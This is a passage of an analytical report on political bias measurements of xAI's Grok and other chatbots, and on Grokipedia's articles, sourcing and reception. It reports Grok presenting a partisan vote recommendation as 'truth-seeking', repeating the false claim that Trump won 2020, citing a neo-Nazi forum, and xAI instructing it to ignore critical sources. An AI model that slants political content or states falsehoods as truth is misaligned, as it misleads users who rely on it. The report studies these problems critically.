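Promptfoo then had each of the four models grade every answer. The average grade ranged from 0.658 with Claude as the judge to 0.718 with GPT-4.1. That difference is about as large as the gap between Grok and Gemini, so the scores depend heavily on the judge. The judges agreed closely on which answers were further left, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any model's distance from 0.5.

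Promptfoo's data don't support its claim that Grok was unusually harsh on Musk's companies. Promptfoo based the claim on Grok's average score falling to 0.514 on questions about them, but the scale measures how left-wing or right-wing the answers are, not how critical. Lower scores are more right-wing, so an answer that defended a Musk company against regulation could easily have lowered the average.

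In late 2025, Anthropic gave models pairs of requests, one from a left-leaning perspective and one from a right-leaning one, and graded whether they treated the two alike. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, according to *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, two Claude models 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* adds that Grok acknowledged opposing views in only 34% of its answers and almost never refused.

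These results are consistent with each other if Grok argued hard for whichever side a user asked it to take but still leaned left when asked for its opinion. The score also depends on how much difference between two answers a grader will tolerate. xAI's paired test suggested much more bias in Grok 4, but it counted differences in tone that Anthropic's graders may have accepted.

### Grok 4.1 in role-play

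*PoliticsBench* is the only one of these tests in which Grok's average fell on the right. It placed each model in 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over a minimum wage or a city's new surveillance cameras. Each scenario had four stages, which introduced conflicting loyalties, a deadline and a sacrifice to make it harder for the model to stay neutral. Three models (Grok 4.1 itself, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) graded the replies on ten traits, of which five counted as liberal and five as conservative. The total could range from −100 on the right to +100 on the left.

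Grok 4.1 averaged −7.81, while the seven other models scored between 25 and 39. Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios that its average was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper also gives overall scores of −17.84 and −22.7 for Grok without explaining the differences, though all three scores are on the right.

When the creators had the judges grade a deliberately balanced answer, it scored +15.5, so zero is not a good guide to the centre here. Measured from +15.5, Grok was about 23 points to the right, and Llama, the leftmost model, was about 23 points to the left.

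The choice of traits also moved Grok's score to the right. *PoliticsBench* treats moral certainty as conservative and nuanced pragmatism as liberal. Grok scored 17.9 out of 20 for certainty and 10.2 for nuance, while Claude scored 10.0 and 17.8. With the paper's weights, these two traits account for about 14 of the 45 points between Grok and Claude in the table of trait scores. So nearly a third of the gap reflects how the chatbots argued, which is weak evidence of the policies they favor. A socialist who was completely sure of himself would also be scored as more conservative for his certainty.

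The other traits do show a difference in values. Grok scored much lower than the other models on egalitarianism and collective responsibility, and higher on individual responsibility. It opposed a carbon tax, a halfway house in the neighbourhood and a $25 minimum wage. But its low score on deference to authority counted as liberal. Claude also opposed the halfway house and the $25 minimum wage, and every model had objections to teaching gender theory in elementary schools.

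### The Washington Post's test of June 2026

The Washington Post tested 30-word answers from Grok and four rivals, as well as from Gab's Arya, in which it found little conservatism. Mediaite reports the results, and The Decoder lists the model versions.

| Model | Only left-leaning | Both | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
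| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The Post correctly concluded that even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often, but the margin was tiny. If there were 30 questions, which would fit the percentages, Grok gave 12 answers with only left-leaning arguments and 10 with only right-leaning ones. Switching two answers from left to right would have reversed the finding. GPT-5.5 would have given 24 answers with only left-leaning arguments and one with only right-leaning ones.

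Mediaite describes Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced, but they were balanced in different ways. Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok usually gave one side, which varied by subject. Someone asking about a single issue would therefore have found Grok more one-sided than Claude, even though Grok's answers balanced out better over the whole set. The 30-word limit may have discouraged models from giving both sides, though Gemini still did so in 93% of its answers.

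Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights. The Decoder saw the match with Musk's public stance as a sign of deliberate intervention. That is possible, and xAI had edited Grok's instructions before, but the match alone doesn't show it, because much of the public shares Musk's view and some of Grok's training text must reflect it.

The Decoder also questioned sorting answers into left and right, since some right-leaning positions in the test conflicted with scientific consensus. This method would make a model look biased if it gave only the well-supported side of a factual question. The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, whose model scored worst.

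### Swedish policy propositions

The most detailed evidence on particular issues comes from Sweden, which held a parliamentary election in September 2026. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 97 propositions from popular Swedish voting guides, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro", and added ten of their own. They combined each proposition with 77 everyday writing tasks, including essays, speeches and social media captions, and phrased every task neutrally, as a request to argue in favour, and as a request to argue against. Between 30 July and 12 August, they sent the resulting 24,717 requests in Swedish to each of six models, including Grok 4.3, through an API service.

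Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the texts into five classes, from wholly in favour of the proposition (+2) to wholly against it (−2), with refusals counted separately. A model's position on a proposition is its average score across all the writing tasks. For example, Grok produced 12 texts in favour of introducing a third legal gender, 25 balanced ones, 37 against and three refusals, which gave it a position of −0.46.

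Grok differed from its rivals most on migration, crime and gender.

| Proposition | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Deport foreign nationals at once even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
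| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

The other models also leaned in favour of most of these conservative proposals, which is surprising given their record elsewhere. This is probably because the "neutral" requests were not entirely neutral. A request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro invites an essay in favour, and no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 propositions. Grok's texts were the most supportive. At least half of them were wholly in favour on 50 propositions, compared with two propositions for ChatGPT's model, which usually wrote balanced texts.

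Grok's higher support for deportation may therefore come partly from a greater readiness to argue for whatever the user mentions. That can't explain its opposition to a third legal gender, where agreeing would have moved it to the left. Grok's positions also had the lowest average correlation with those of the other models, at 0.63, while the other models' averages ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. If Grok had only agreed slightly more with every proposition, it would still have ranked them in the same order as the other models did, so its priorities were different.

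All six models were closest to the positions of the Social Democrats, the main party of the left. Grok was almost equally close to the Moderates, the prime minister's conservative party, with an average distance of 1.49 points from each. Of the six models, Grok was the furthest from the Left Party (1.92) and the closest to the nationalist Sweden Democrats (1.57).

None of these differences between parties was statistically significant for any model once Bruinsma and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons. The distances are also hard to interpret because the voting guides give parties no neutral option, so a model that was perfectly balanced on everything would still be between one and two points from every party. Bruinsma and colleagues also published before people had finished checking Gemini's sorting.

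### Why the results differ

The Post and a Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 within about two months of each other. Both found it to the right of most of its rivals, but the Post put it slightly left of centre and the Swedish study put it level with the main parties of the left and the right. Because both tested the same version, an update to Grok can't explain the difference.

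Some of the difference comes from where each country's political centre lies. The Post counted support for a single-payer health system as left-wing, but public healthcare is ordinary policy in Sweden. The Social Democrats have also become tougher on crime, so a model can favour harsh sentences and still be close to the party. Rozado described his 2025 ranking as mostly American in outlook and warned that it might not apply elsewhere.

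A test's format matters at least as much. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning positions in 80% of its 30-word answers to the Post, but in the Swedish study most of its texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 propositions. The comparison is imperfect because the exact OpenAI models may have differed, but the difference is large for one company's products within one summer. Two questionnaires with the same forced-choice format can also give different results, as the Political Compass and the Pew quiz did when Brookings gave Grok both. Pew's quiz has only 16 questions, and some ask directly about the parties, so a model that answers unfavorably about Republicans can score as liberal whatever its answers on taxes.

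Free Systems reports that language models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. This could help explain why Grok looked fairly centrist in Rozado's and Promptfoo's tests but strongly left-leaning to Westwood's readers. Those readers preferred careful, balanced answers, which Grok rarely gave. A blunt argument for abolishing the death penalty probably looks more partisan to a reader than a hedged one, even if both would count as the same answer on a questionnaire. Nobody has tested this on Grok, but it would be easy to rewrite its answers in a more cautious tone and show readers both versions.

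A test through the API may miss the instructions that xAI gives Grok on X. The Times found that these instructions could change more than half of Grok's answers in a few weeks, so any score for Grok should be reported with the date and interface as well as the version number. TrackingAI (2023), a website that plots chatbots on the political compass, similarly advises readers to check the period and averaging method before comparing its charts.

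### Which positions moved

| Version | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, December 2023 | Political Compass | Left-libertarian, close to ChatGPT |
| Grok Beta, 2025 ranking | Four measures combined | Second least biased of 20, moderately left |
| Grok 3, spring 2025 | Four questionnaires | Closest to the centre of five models |
| xAI's models, May 2025 | American readers | Second most left-leaning of eight companies |
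| Grok, late summer 2025 | American readers | Most left-leaning major model |
| Grok with X's instructions, May to July 2025 | 41 survey questions | Over half of answers moved right, about a third left |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 2,500 statements, forced choice, AI judge | 0.655, where 0.5 is the centre and 1 is far left |
| Grok 4.1, 2026 paper | Role-play, AI judges | −7.81, slightly right but not significantly |
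| Grok 4.3, June 2026 | 30-word answers, scored by a reporter | 40% left only, 33% right only, 27% both |
| Grok 4.3, July to August 2026 | Swedish writing tasks, AI judge | Social Democrats and Moderates tied as closest |

The evidence that Grok moved to the right is strongest on gender. In July 2025, its answer on the number of genders changed from "potentially infinite" to two within three days. A year later, Grok 4.3 took only the conservative side on transgender rights in the Post's test, and it opposed a third legal gender when asked in Swedish. The answers were consistent even though the questions and countries differed.

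In the Swedish study, Grok 4.3 was to the right of its rivals on migration and crime, but nobody seems to have tested earlier versions on the same propositions. Grok may have moved to the right, or it may always have differed from its rivals on these subjects.

Grok's economic views are less clear. The July 2025 instructions moved its answers on government and the economy to the right, but the version of Grok 4 that Promptfoo tested that year still supported a $15 minimum wage and a tax on fortunes above $50 million. Grok 4.1 later opposed a $25 minimum wage, but this doesn't show that its position had changed, since many people who would accept a $15 minimum would reject a $25 one.

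In 2025, many of Grok's answers on social issues, including abortion and discrimination, moved left despite xAI's edits. The shift on abortion may not have lasted, since *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found large differences between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 on the subject.

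## Political slant in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia Grok writes

Tests of Grok's stated positions measure how it answers when asked for a view. Since October 2025, xAI has also used Grok to write Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia whose articles run to thousands of words and seldom state an opinion outright. Musk presents it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia, which he calls "Wokipedia" (Paoli, *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*, 2025).

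### How Grok produces the articles

A month before Grokipedia's launch, Musk said Grok would read a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite the page to fix the errors and "add the missing context".

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, many of them copied from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of them within days and found that 56% carried a notice crediting Wikipedia, compared with only 7% of articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial. Triedman does contract work for a branch of the foundation that runs Wikipedia. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, likewise found that Grok was more likely to rewrite a page if Wikipedia's editors had recently been undoing each other's changes. But the strongest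 predictor of a rewrite was the number of references on the Wikipedia page.

xAI has not published the details of the process. *LLMpedia* (2026), a paper on another machine-written encyclopedia, reports that one Grokipedia article contained leftover text from Grok's calls to outside tools, and that another confused a politician with a basketball player. Grok probably looks up sources while it writes, as it does for many chat answers.

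Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to make them. By early 2026, Grok was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions and accepting about two-thirds of its own, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026 and no changes after 24 April. Edits had resumed by the end of September, when xAI released version 0.3, as ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) reported.

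Grokipedia had over 6 million articles by August 2026 and an estimated 6.7 million visits that June. Some people also read its content in the answers of AI systems, without visiting the site. DiResta and Robertson refer to a March count of roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in such answers, most often from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia.

### Selection, emphasis and sources

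A chatbot that answers "yes" when asked whether abortion should be banned has taken a side. A biography of a governor who signed an abortion ban can lean without stating a position, even if every sentence is accurate, through which events the writer includes, how prominently they appear, and whose accounts the writer trusts.

Grok constantly chooses which facts to include. It once proposed adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's article that the Democratic congresswoman had refused an interview with a Fox News host. It then rejected the proposal, calling the episode a "minor interpersonal conflict". The article would have been accurate either way. One such decision can't reveal a slant, but thousands might if Grok included trivial quarrels involving one party and left out those involving the other.

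Triedman and Mantzarlis give two examples of emphasis. Grokipedia's introduction to Pramila Jayapal, another Democrat in Congress, mentioned the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state". Its article on Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, described criticism of low prosecution rates for child sexual exploitation when he was chief prosecutor. Triedman and Mantzarlis picked these articles because they differed greatly from Wikipedia's, so the examples don't show how often Grok uses emphasis this way.

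In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) measured the political leaning of the news outlets that the two sites cite. They compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. According to an earlier version of the paper, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), they scored each outlet from −1 (left) to +1 (right) and averaged the scores of the outlets that an article cited, counting an outlet each time it appeared.

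In 34% of the pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles, both the text and the sources were very similar. In the other 66%, Grokipedia's news sources were further to the right on average than Wikipedia's, though in many articles they were further to the left. The rightward shift was strongest in religion, history, and literature and art. Even in this 66%, the news outlets Grok cited most still leaned mostly left. Musk had criticised Wikipedia for relying on outlets such as *The New York Times*, but Grok changed the sourcing less than his complaints would suggest.

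This method scores outlets, not individual reports. An article could cite a left-leaning newspaper ten times for a Democrat's scandals and still count as left-leaning. The method also covers only news media, which leaves out some of Grokipedia's more unusual sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations with Grok that users had shared. The introduction to the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites one in which the user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him.

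### Biographies of 1,614 American politicians

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared the wording of the two sites' biographies of Democratic and Republican politicians, from Andrew Jackson to current members of Congress. They collected 1,162 pairs of biographies in February 2026. On 8 November, five days after the midterm elections, they collected the same pairs again and added 452 more, mainly of officeholders and candidates.

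The researchers split each biography into sentences and gave these to Political DEBATE, a language model that classifies political text. For each sentence, the model estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and, separately, the probability that the author supports liberals. The researchers averaged each probability over the biography. The biography's lean is its conservative average minus its liberal average. Its shift is its lean on Grokipedia minus its lean on Wikipedia, so a positive shift means Grokipedia's version reads as more conservative.

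Wikipedia's biography of Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, says that he signed the "Heartbeat Bill" in April 2019, which prohibited abortions after the detection of a fetal heartbeat. Grokipedia's sentence has the same facts but begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost 0 for the first sentence and almost 1 for the second. The added phrase is accurate, and Musk could call it missing context, but "pro-life" is the term that opponents of abortion use for themselves. The score for DeWine's whole biography rose from 0.056 on Wikipedia to 0.182 on Grokipedia, a typical change for a Republican.

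| February 2026 | 572 Republicans | 590 Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies that read as more conservative on Grokipedia | 89% | 53% |
| Change in probability that the author supports conservatives | +0.129 | +0.044 |
| Change in probability that the author supports liberals | +0.002 | +0.043 |
| Average shift | +0.126 | +0.001 |

Grok's general style does not explain the Republican result, because the average shift was only 0.002 across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, most of which were of people outside American politics. In a simple phrase count, expressions typical of Republican speeches in Congress were also more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but not in its biographies of Democrats. In November, the average shifts for the same people were 0.125 for Republicans and 0.000 for Democrats, so the March rewrite and the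 new version had made almost no difference.

### Party bias and a stretched spectrum

To test whether these figures show that Grok favours Republicans, Koch and Posztos used DW-NOMINATE, a score based on roll-call votes in Congress that runs from roughly −1 for the most liberal members to +1 for the most conservative. The score was available for 1,022 of the politicians.

The shift in a biography's lean from Wikipedia to Grokipedia grew with the politician's own voting record, whereas party bias alone would shift the biographies of moderate and hardline Republicans by about the same amount. For each point on the voting scale, a biography's lean rises by 0.210 on Wikipedia and by 0.437 on Grokipedia, about twice as much. The ratio was also close to two within each party. Wikipedia's biographies of liberals already read as somewhat more liberal than those of conservatives, and the gap is wider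 on Grokipedia.

Koch and Posztos fitted a straight line to the shifts (shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score). The table applies this line to five invented politicians. The last column omits the 0.067 to show how an even stretch around the middle of the scale would look.

| Invented politician | Voting score | Shift on the fitted line | Shift under an even stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal Democrat | −0.6 | −0.069 | −0.136 |
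| Typical Democrat | −0.3 | −0.001 | −0.068 |
| Moderate Democrat | −0.1 | +0.044 | −0.023 |
| Moderate Republican | +0.3 | +0.135 | +0.068 |
| Very conservative Republican | +0.6 | +0.203 | +0.136 |

About half of Democrats can move right while the Democratic average stays the same, because the most liberal Democrats move left and offset the moderates, who move right. Every Republican in the table is on the same side of the turning point as the moderate Democrats, so they all move right.

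The table also shows that the stretch is lopsided, with its turning point at about −0.3, among ordinary Democrats, rather than at 0. An even stretch would have moved Democrats left about as far as it moved Republicans right, but Grokipedia moved Republicans right and did not move Democrats as a group. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the spectrum "rather than favoring a party". Their evidence for the stretch is strong, but it came with an overall move to the right. It is harder to say how much of that move counts as bias, because 0 on a scale of congressional votes may not be the political centre.

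They suggest that Grok may be writing about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The DeWine sentence fits this, but the averages for Democrats fit less well, because their biographies gained equal amounts of conservative-sounding and liberal-sounding text. Perhaps liberal Democrats' biographies gained the liberal-sounding text and moderates' biographies gained the conservative-sounding text. Or each Democrat's biography may have gained both praise from supporters and criticism from opponents, while Republicans' biographies mostly did not. The published averages are consistent with both explanations.

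The study's main weakness is its classifier, which can't distinguish taking sides from describing a politician's positions in detail. An article that lists more of a senator's votes against gun control would read as more conservative even if its tone were neutral. Grokipedia's articles are often longer, which could have produced the whole effect, but the ratio held up in the third of pairs closest in length. Koch and Posztos also couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or Claude would have widened the spectrum in the same way. If they would, the cause is more likely to be how language models write biographies than anything xAI did.

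### Races where Musk spent money

Musk's political action committee, America PAC, reported spending more than $270 million on the 2024 and 2026 elections. If he or his staff had adjusted Grokipedia to help particular candidates, its articles on the Republicans he backed should have shifted further than those on others.

Koch and Posztos compared 27 Republicans in races where the PAC had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where it had not. The average shift was 0.172 for the first group and 0.156 for the second. The difference of 0.016 is well within what chance could produce (95% confidence interval −0.039 to 0.072). Grok also hadn't edited the backed candidates' articles more often during the campaign (22%, against 26% for the other group).

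The test covered so few politicians that it could have missed slight favouritism towards Musk's candidates. It can rule out only an extra shift more than about half as large as the one other Republicans got. It also tests only for special treatment of Musk's candidates. xAI could have told Grok to write more sympathetically about conservatives in general, which would have shifted both groups together.

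### Four language models as judges

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, published in July 2026, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie covered far more countries and examined a different question, whether an article was for or against the person it described. They used the two sites' articles on 1,394 people who had served in government in 145 countries between 2016 and 2023, only 75 of them American. Experts had already rated the politicians' parties on nine subjects, including economics, immigration and LGBT equality, so the study did not rely on the models to identify who was left-wing.

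Four models (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5) then rated each article on a five-point scale from −2, strongly biased against the politician, to +2, strongly biased in favour. All four, including Grok, rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often than Grokipedia's, which Grok wrote.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
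| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

The two sites also favoured different politicians. On Grokipedia, ratings rose by 0.22 points for each standard deviation that a politician's party was further right on economics, while on Wikipedia they hardly changed. For parties that support LGBT equality, ratings fell by 0.10 on Grokipedia and rose by 0.08 on Wikipedia. Wikipedia also portrayed politicians from parties that welcome immigration slightly more favourably. Some of Grokipedia's slant doesn't fit a simple left-right pattern, since it portrayed politicians more favourably if their parties were committed to democratic norms, but also if they were more populist.

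By the audit's estimates, a politician one standard deviation to the economic right of average, and average in everything else, gets a rating 0.39 points higher on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. A politician equally far to the left gets one 0.06 points lower. This looks like favour towards the economic right. It complicates the idea that Grok writes in the voice of each politician's own supporters, which should make politicians at both ends look better on Grokipedia. However, the audit used parties' positions instead of individual voting records, and most of its politicians were not American, so both studies could be right about their own samples.

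### How far to trust the judges

The share of articles that count as biased depends almost entirely on which model judges them. Claude rated 85% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, and DeepSeek 16%. All four models gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles, though they seldom disagreed about the direction of the bias. The comparison between the two sites is more reliable than either site's score, because each model read both articles about the same person, so any bias it had against that person would affect both ratings.

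That doesn't help if the judges favor Wikipedia's way of writing. Language models learn from Wikipedia, and most of them lean left, so they may rate an article that resembles Wikipedia's as neutral whatever its slant. Vlahos and colleagues defined neutrality for the judges in terms close to Wikipedia's own policy. When they removed the definition for a sample of 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. The definition therefore had little effect on the ratings, but the models could have learned the same standard in training.

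Vlahos and colleagues argue that the bias is real because Grok also found it in its own articles. This makes simple favouritism by the judges less likely, since there is no obvious reason for Grok to underrate its own work. But Grok was trained on much the same text as the other three judges and probably applies a similar standard for how an encyclopedia should sound. Any instructions xAI used for Grokipedia may have moved the articles away from that standard, and Grok could then detect the difference when judging them without those instructions.

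Neither this audit nor Koch and Posztos's study checked its scores against readers' judgments. A future study could do so by showing people unlabelled pairs of biographies, as Westwood and colleagues did with chatbots' answers.

### Whether Wikipedia is the right baseline

All these studies compare Grokipedia with Wikipedia, which Musk claims is itself slanted. Rozado's 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute gives him some support. It found "suggestive evidence" of political bias in Wikipedia, including more positive language around the names of prominent left-leaning American politicians than right-leaning ones. The July audit's result on LGBT equality points in a similar direction. A move to the right of Wikipedia could therefore correct an existing slant.

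Some criticism of Grokipedia's sources has the same problem. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 11.7% of Grokipedia articles without a Wikipedia notice cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles, but Wikipedia was bound to do well on its own list. By independent ratings, the share of citations to very low-quality sources was also three times higher on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, though it was only 0.03%. These sources included Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum that Grokipedia cited 42 times and Wikipedia never cited.

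The stretched spectrum is harder to defend as a correction. The most liberal Democrats' biographies read as more liberal on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Correcting a liberal slant throughout Wikipedia would move every biography to the right by a similar amount, and correcting unfairness to Republicans alone would leave Democrats' biographies unchanged.

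## How users received these chatbots

Grok has a far larger audience than Grokipedia, and probably than any other chatbot marketed as a political alternative to ChatGPT. But X shows Grok to people regardless of their political views, so the size of its audience is weak evidence that they wanted an anti-woke chatbot.

### How many people use them

SpaceX (2026) reported in its listing prospectus that about 117 million people a month were using Grok's features in March 2026. That was nearly a third more than the 89 million or so at the end of 2025, a figure reported in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). Growth may then have stalled. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that Grok's monthly users fell 5% that spring and that downloads in April and May were 22% lower than a year earlier (Barchart, 2026).

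X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users. Social Media Today (2026) calculated that only about 21% of them used Grok, even though X users could tag it in a post or open it from a menu. Fortune (2026) counted 1.9 million subscribers to Grok's paid plans, or 1.6% of its users, compared with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025.

In February 2026, 8% of American adults, or a little over 20 million people, said they used Grok, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). ChatGPT had 44%, Google's Gemini 24%, Microsoft's Copilot 17%, Meta AI 14% and Anthropic's Claude 6%. Grok's users were mostly men, with 11% of men and 4% of women using it. Men and women were equally likely to use ChatGPT.

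Gab AI's audience is much harder to estimate. The best public indication of interest is the roughly 92,000 posts that tagged Arya on X in the summer of 2025. RightWingGPT was available only through Rozado's private demo and to researchers who asked for access. Most of what is known about how users received these chatbots therefore concerns Grok.

### Politics or convenience

xAI opened Grok to non-paying users of X in December 2024. DW describes thousands of users asking "Hey, @Grok, is this true?" under posts they had doubts about. They could have pasted the same post into ChatGPT, but that takes longer, and nobody else in the thread would have seen the answer.

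Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 posts from conversations on X that involved Grok. In 54.4% of the prompts, users wanted context or verification, and most users prompted Grok only once. Someone who tags Grok once under a viral post probably did not choose it over ChatGPT for its politics. Paying subscribers chose Grok more deliberately, though some of them must be paying for help with code or pictures.

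Party loyalty also seems to have little effect on whether Americans use chatbots at all. In Pew's February survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used them. Conservatives have also kept using ChatGPT despite calling it woke. EMI Research Solutions, a market research firm, found that 56% of Republicans had recently used it, compared with 51% of Democrats and 49% of independents. These figures show that most Republicans who wanted a chatbot were willing to use one with a reputation for leaning left, though they don't show which party Grok's users prefer.

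### Conservatives' complaints and praise

Musk promised in December 2023 to move Grok closer to neutral, and over the next two years he promised to fix several embarrassing replies, but conservatives kept finding more. On 4 November 2025, when several states held elections, the X account Insider Wire posted a screenshot in which Grok, shown a sample ballot from Virginia, recommended voting for every Democrat on it. Libs of TikTok, a popular conservative account, tagged Musk and asked why Grok was telling everyone to vote for Democrats.

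A writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) tried to reproduce the result. Grok didn't recommend a candidate in Virginia or New York, but it did advise a "yes" vote on California's Proposition 50, which let Democrats redraw the state's congressional districts to offset Republican gains in Texas. PJ Media called this "election interference", a serious charge to base on a few screenshots and one clear retry. The wording of the reply should still have worried Musk, because Grok said its recommendation followed from "a truth-seeking view", the phrase he had used to sell it. Whether one party should answer another's gerrymander with its own is a judgement about fairness, and calling either answer truth-seeking makes it sound more authoritative than it is.

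Later that month, a comparison with ChatGPT went in Grok's favour. Mint reported that an X user had asked Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.1 for "a hard yes or no" on whether Donald Trump is a fascist. Both answered no, but ChatGPT limited its answer to "at least" the strict historical sense and added that many political scientists see fascistic tendencies in some of his rhetoric and actions. Vice President JD Vance responded that some of the political bias in AI models was "absurd". Other users blamed training on Reddit, and one called for regulation, arguing that AI could turn voters against conservative candidates.

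Both chatbots gave the same verdict, so the complaint was about ChatGPT's second sentence, a checkable claim about what scholars think. Mint also mentions that Grok's recent answers to users had included the false claim that Trump won the 2020 election, so users who wanted accuracy had at least as much reason to complain about Grok that month.

By February 2026, when Musk promoted Grok 4.20 as "BASED", conservatives such as Katie Miller were praising it for that same quality. Their warmer reception may reflect a real change in the product. Brookings concluded from its tests that chatbots had changed little in response to the new politics in Washington, with Grok the one clear exception. In October 2026, a year after the complaints about sample ballots, Grok 4.7 mostly recommended Republicans in Convovo's test. Different people put different questions to different versions of Grok, so these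 results don't prove that the complaints led xAI to change anything. Still, a conservative in 2025 and a liberal in 2026 could each have found good evidence that Grok favored the other side.

Musk and well-known accounts picked most of these examples. People share screenshots of answers they find outrageous or satisfying, and rarely the many dull ones, so the public argument is a poor guide to what ordinary conservatives thought of Grok.

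### Critics who quoted Grok against Musk

Musk's opponents used Grok's early political leanings to mock him. Shortly after the 2024 presidential election, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Grok who would make the better president. It answered Kamala Harris, and its reasons included abortion rights and inclusivity. "Which one is supposed to be the left-wing propaganda machine again?" Altman wrote on X. Tangermann reported in Futurism's *Sam Altman Points Out* that Musk replied within two hours with screenshots in which Grok refused to choose.

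Both men may have posted genuine answers, since chatbots vary their replies. xAI could also have changed Grok in between, a possibility Tangermann raised. Altman added that ChatGPT consistently scored as the least biased in evaluations. But a few months later, Rozado's ranking placed an early Grok well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Critics also liked to quote Grok's answers about Musk himself. That same November, one answer described him as a major spreader of misinformation, three months before someone at xAI instructed Grok to ignore sources making that accusation. The answer combined what journalists, researchers and other X users had already written, and wasn't based on inside knowledge of Musk. It was therefore only as credible as those sources, and would have been equally credible coming from ChatGPT, although such a claim seems more credible when it comes from Musk's own product.

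### Who asks Grok to check posts, and whose posts

Grok's political reputation matters more when people rely on it to settle arguments. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok or Perplexity, whose chatbot also answers posts there, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. Bobek and colleagues' figure is higher, at 54.4%, probably because it also covers people who only wanted background. The most common message to Grok was some form of "is this true", according to Indicator (2026), a publication about online deception.

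People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. Both chatbots were available on X, so the political mix of its users can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence that some users choose a chatbot partly for its politics or its owner's.

Republicans who preferred Grok to a supposedly woke rival would still often have read that a fellow Republican was wrong. Users of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. These ratings don't measure how truthful each party is on X, because people choose which posts to question and presumably pick doubtful ones. But earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people had found the same pattern.

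Grok was a mediocre fact-checker. On a sample of 100 posts, its replies on X agreed with human fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's agreed 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Grok did better through the API, where its agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly below their agreement with each other. xAI's instructions for the public account, or the need to answer quickly, may have made the X version worse. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both checked, and on 13.6% one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

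DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the June 2025 conflict and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers to people trying to verify what they were seeing.

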